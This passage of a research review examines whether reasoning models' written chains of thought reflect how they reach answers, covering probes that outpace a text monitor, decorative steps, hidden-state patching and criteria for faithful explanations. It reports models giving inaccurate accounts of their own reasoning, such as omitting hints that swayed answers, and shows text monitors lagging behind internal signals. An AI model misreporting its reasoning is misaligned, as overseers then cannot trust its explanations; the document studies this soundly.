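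The researchers tried three ways of predicting the model's final choice at many points in each trace. A probe used the hidden states up to that point, giving more weight to some tokens than others. Forced answering cut the trace off and made the model choose. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named an answer only if the model seemed to have committed to one.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up much later. The researchers call reasoning of this kind performative. To measure it, they calculated how much faster or slower the monitor's accuracy rose than that of each other method:

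| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answers against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near 0 means the probe's and the monitor's accuracies rose at about the same rate, as they did for DeepSeek-R1 on the harder questions. Boppana and colleagues interpret this as genuine reasoning. But because the measure compares slopes, it would also be 0 if the probe stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant amount.

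Early in the trace, the probe was less accurate for DeepSeek distillations of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters than for the full model, so these smaller models seem to need more of their written reasoning to answer the same questions.

An early prediction of the final answer doesn't prove that the model's answer is already fixed. On easy questions, the model's first guess is usually right, so a probe that reads the guess will usually predict the final answer too. In one of the paper's examples, a question about Python 3 syntax, the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer reached 90 per cent before the model identified the difference between versions and changed its answer.

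The researchers also counted points where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They state in the abstract that these occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence. The pattern is weaker in their figures for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, where these points made up 2.0 per cent of steps in traces where the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or above throughout, and 4.5 per cent in the others. Within a trace, the points didn't reliably coincide with the shifts.

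Ending DeepSeek-R1's traces once the probe was confident enough kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy and saved 68 per cent of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 50 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. Even the traces that look genuine therefore contain a lot of text that is rarely needed to reach the answer. An influence matrix can still show strong links among the steps in that text. Nikankin and colleagues reduce this problem by cutting each trace at its sufficient prefix.

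### Decorative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues ask the same question about individual steps, and call a step decorative if it has little causal effect on the answer. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B had a True-Thinking Score of 0.005 or less. The share was about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation on competition problems, only 6.4 per cent of steps scored above 0.3. High and low scores were mixed throughout the traces, and some of the decorative steps were self-checks.

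These shares probably include many steps that the model needed. Early in a long solution, a model forced to answer immediately might give its eventual answer a 1 per cent probability whether or not the latest step is altered. That step would score close to 0 even if the rest of the solution depends on it. Consistent with this, the researchers found that later steps score higher on average and that most low-scoring steps are intermediate calculations.

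Testing each step with the whole trace in place has a different weakness. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) describes a format confound in studies that corrupt steps and measure the loss of accuracy. If the benchmark's chains end with a line that states the answer, the model can copy it however badly a researcher corrupts the earlier steps.

Pruning provides some support for the scores. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces preserved most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Training a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 pruned traces also shortened its reasoning on MATH from 732 to 488 tokens, with accuracy unchanged at 88 per cent. This is a reduction of one third, to 67 per cent of the original length, although the paper describes it as a reduction of 66 per cent.

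The researchers also changed whether a model used a step. They subtracted the average hidden state of low-scoring steps from that of high-scoring ones, then added this vector to a step containing an error that the model had ignored. In the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, this changed the answer from correct to wrong in 55.0 per cent of cases on AMC competition problems, compared with 4.0 per cent for a random vector. Subtracting the vector from a step whose error had misled the model restored the correct answer in 55.7 per cent of cases, compared with 26.9 per cent. Each figure is for the layer that worked best.

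The probe results of Nikankin and colleagues lack this kind of intervention. However, the intervention doesn't show that the model normally uses this vector to determine which steps matter. Adding the vector also increased attention to the step by 193 per cent on average, so it may work mainly by making the text more prominent.

### What the later step used

Even when one step clearly influences another, the score doesn't identify what passed between them. In the pen problem, s5 could use the number 31 from s4, copy s4's wording, or use information in s4's hidden states that doesn't appear in the text. A flip-to-target patch can separate these possibilities, but most influence scores can't.

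The hidden states can support a different answer from the one in the text. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) tests this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model writes a reasoning trace. The researchers then prompt it to answer the same question directly and patch hidden states from the trace into this second run, trying different positions and layers. For 99.5 per cent of the examples, at least one patch produced the correct answer. Among the examples where the trace had ended in a wrong answer, only six had no patch that worked.

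If the pen trace contained the mistake "36 - 5 = 32", one of its hidden states might still lead the model to 62. A high score for that step's influence on the next wouldn't show whether the model had used the wrong number or the information in the hidden state.

The 99.5 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because each example allows many attempts. A 200-token trace in a 32-layer model has 6,400 combinations of position and layer. If each patch had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the correct answer by accident, at least one would succeed in 99.8 per cent of such traces.

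The density of successful patches is better evidence. A randomly chosen correct trace had a higher density than a randomly chosen incorrect one 82 per cent of the time. The paper concludes that failed traces can contain enough information for the right answer, but that other hidden states dominate. In a follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a linear probe could predict from a single hidden state whether patching it would produce the correct answer. Such a pattern would be unlikely if the successes were all accidental.

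A step can also matter even if the model doesn't use its meaning. Barez and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens let models solve problems they had previously failed. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute. Blocking attention to a step made up only of dots could therefore produce a high influence score.

### Does a trace explain an answer?

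Barez and colleagues argue that a written trace isn't enough to explain an answer. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation. The steps must be causally relevant, so that changing them can change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning given rather than on a hidden objective. The trace must include all the critical causes. It should also be logically sound, although they relax this condition because a trace can accurately describe bad reasoning.

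A model's account of its reasoning can omit or misstate how it reached an answer. When a prompt contained a hint that affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal features as it added 36 and 59 found that it combined a rough estimate with memorised sums. When asked how it had done the addition, it described carrying digits as people do on paper.

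They therefore want researchers to match each written step to the activations behind it, alter those activations, and measure the effect on later steps and the answer. A trace that passes this test would be "causal", which they consider a weaker property than faithfulness because the trace could still omit other causes. They acknowledge that the tests require a lot of computation, may put the model in states it wouldn't normally reach, and mostly work on single tokens rather than whole steps.

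The main reply is that on hard problems the model needs the written steps as working memory. Pan and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve certain problems whose number of sequential operations grows with the input. Writing intermediate results avoids this limit. Pan and colleagues also describe Sprague and colleagues' comparison of 20 benchmarks, in which written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. DeepSeek-R1's results fit this pattern because its answers became predictable only gradually on the harder questions.

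This reply is convincing for the trace as a whole, but not for every step. A model can depend on some written calculations and still add checks that have no effect. It can also depend on the text for something other than its plain meaning, as the filler experiments show. Barez and colleagues accept that written steps can be necessary on complex tasks and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task.

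Much of the remaining disagreement is about what an explanation has to include. Intervening on the written steps can reveal a good deal about whether the answer depended on them, but a complete list of causes requires more than an influence matrix, which covers only the text the researcher includes. Adding the prompt as a column could reveal that the answer depended on a hint the trace never mentioned. But a memorised answer or a bias acquired in training doesn't correspond to any one sentence, so even perfectly accurate scores between steps would leave it out.
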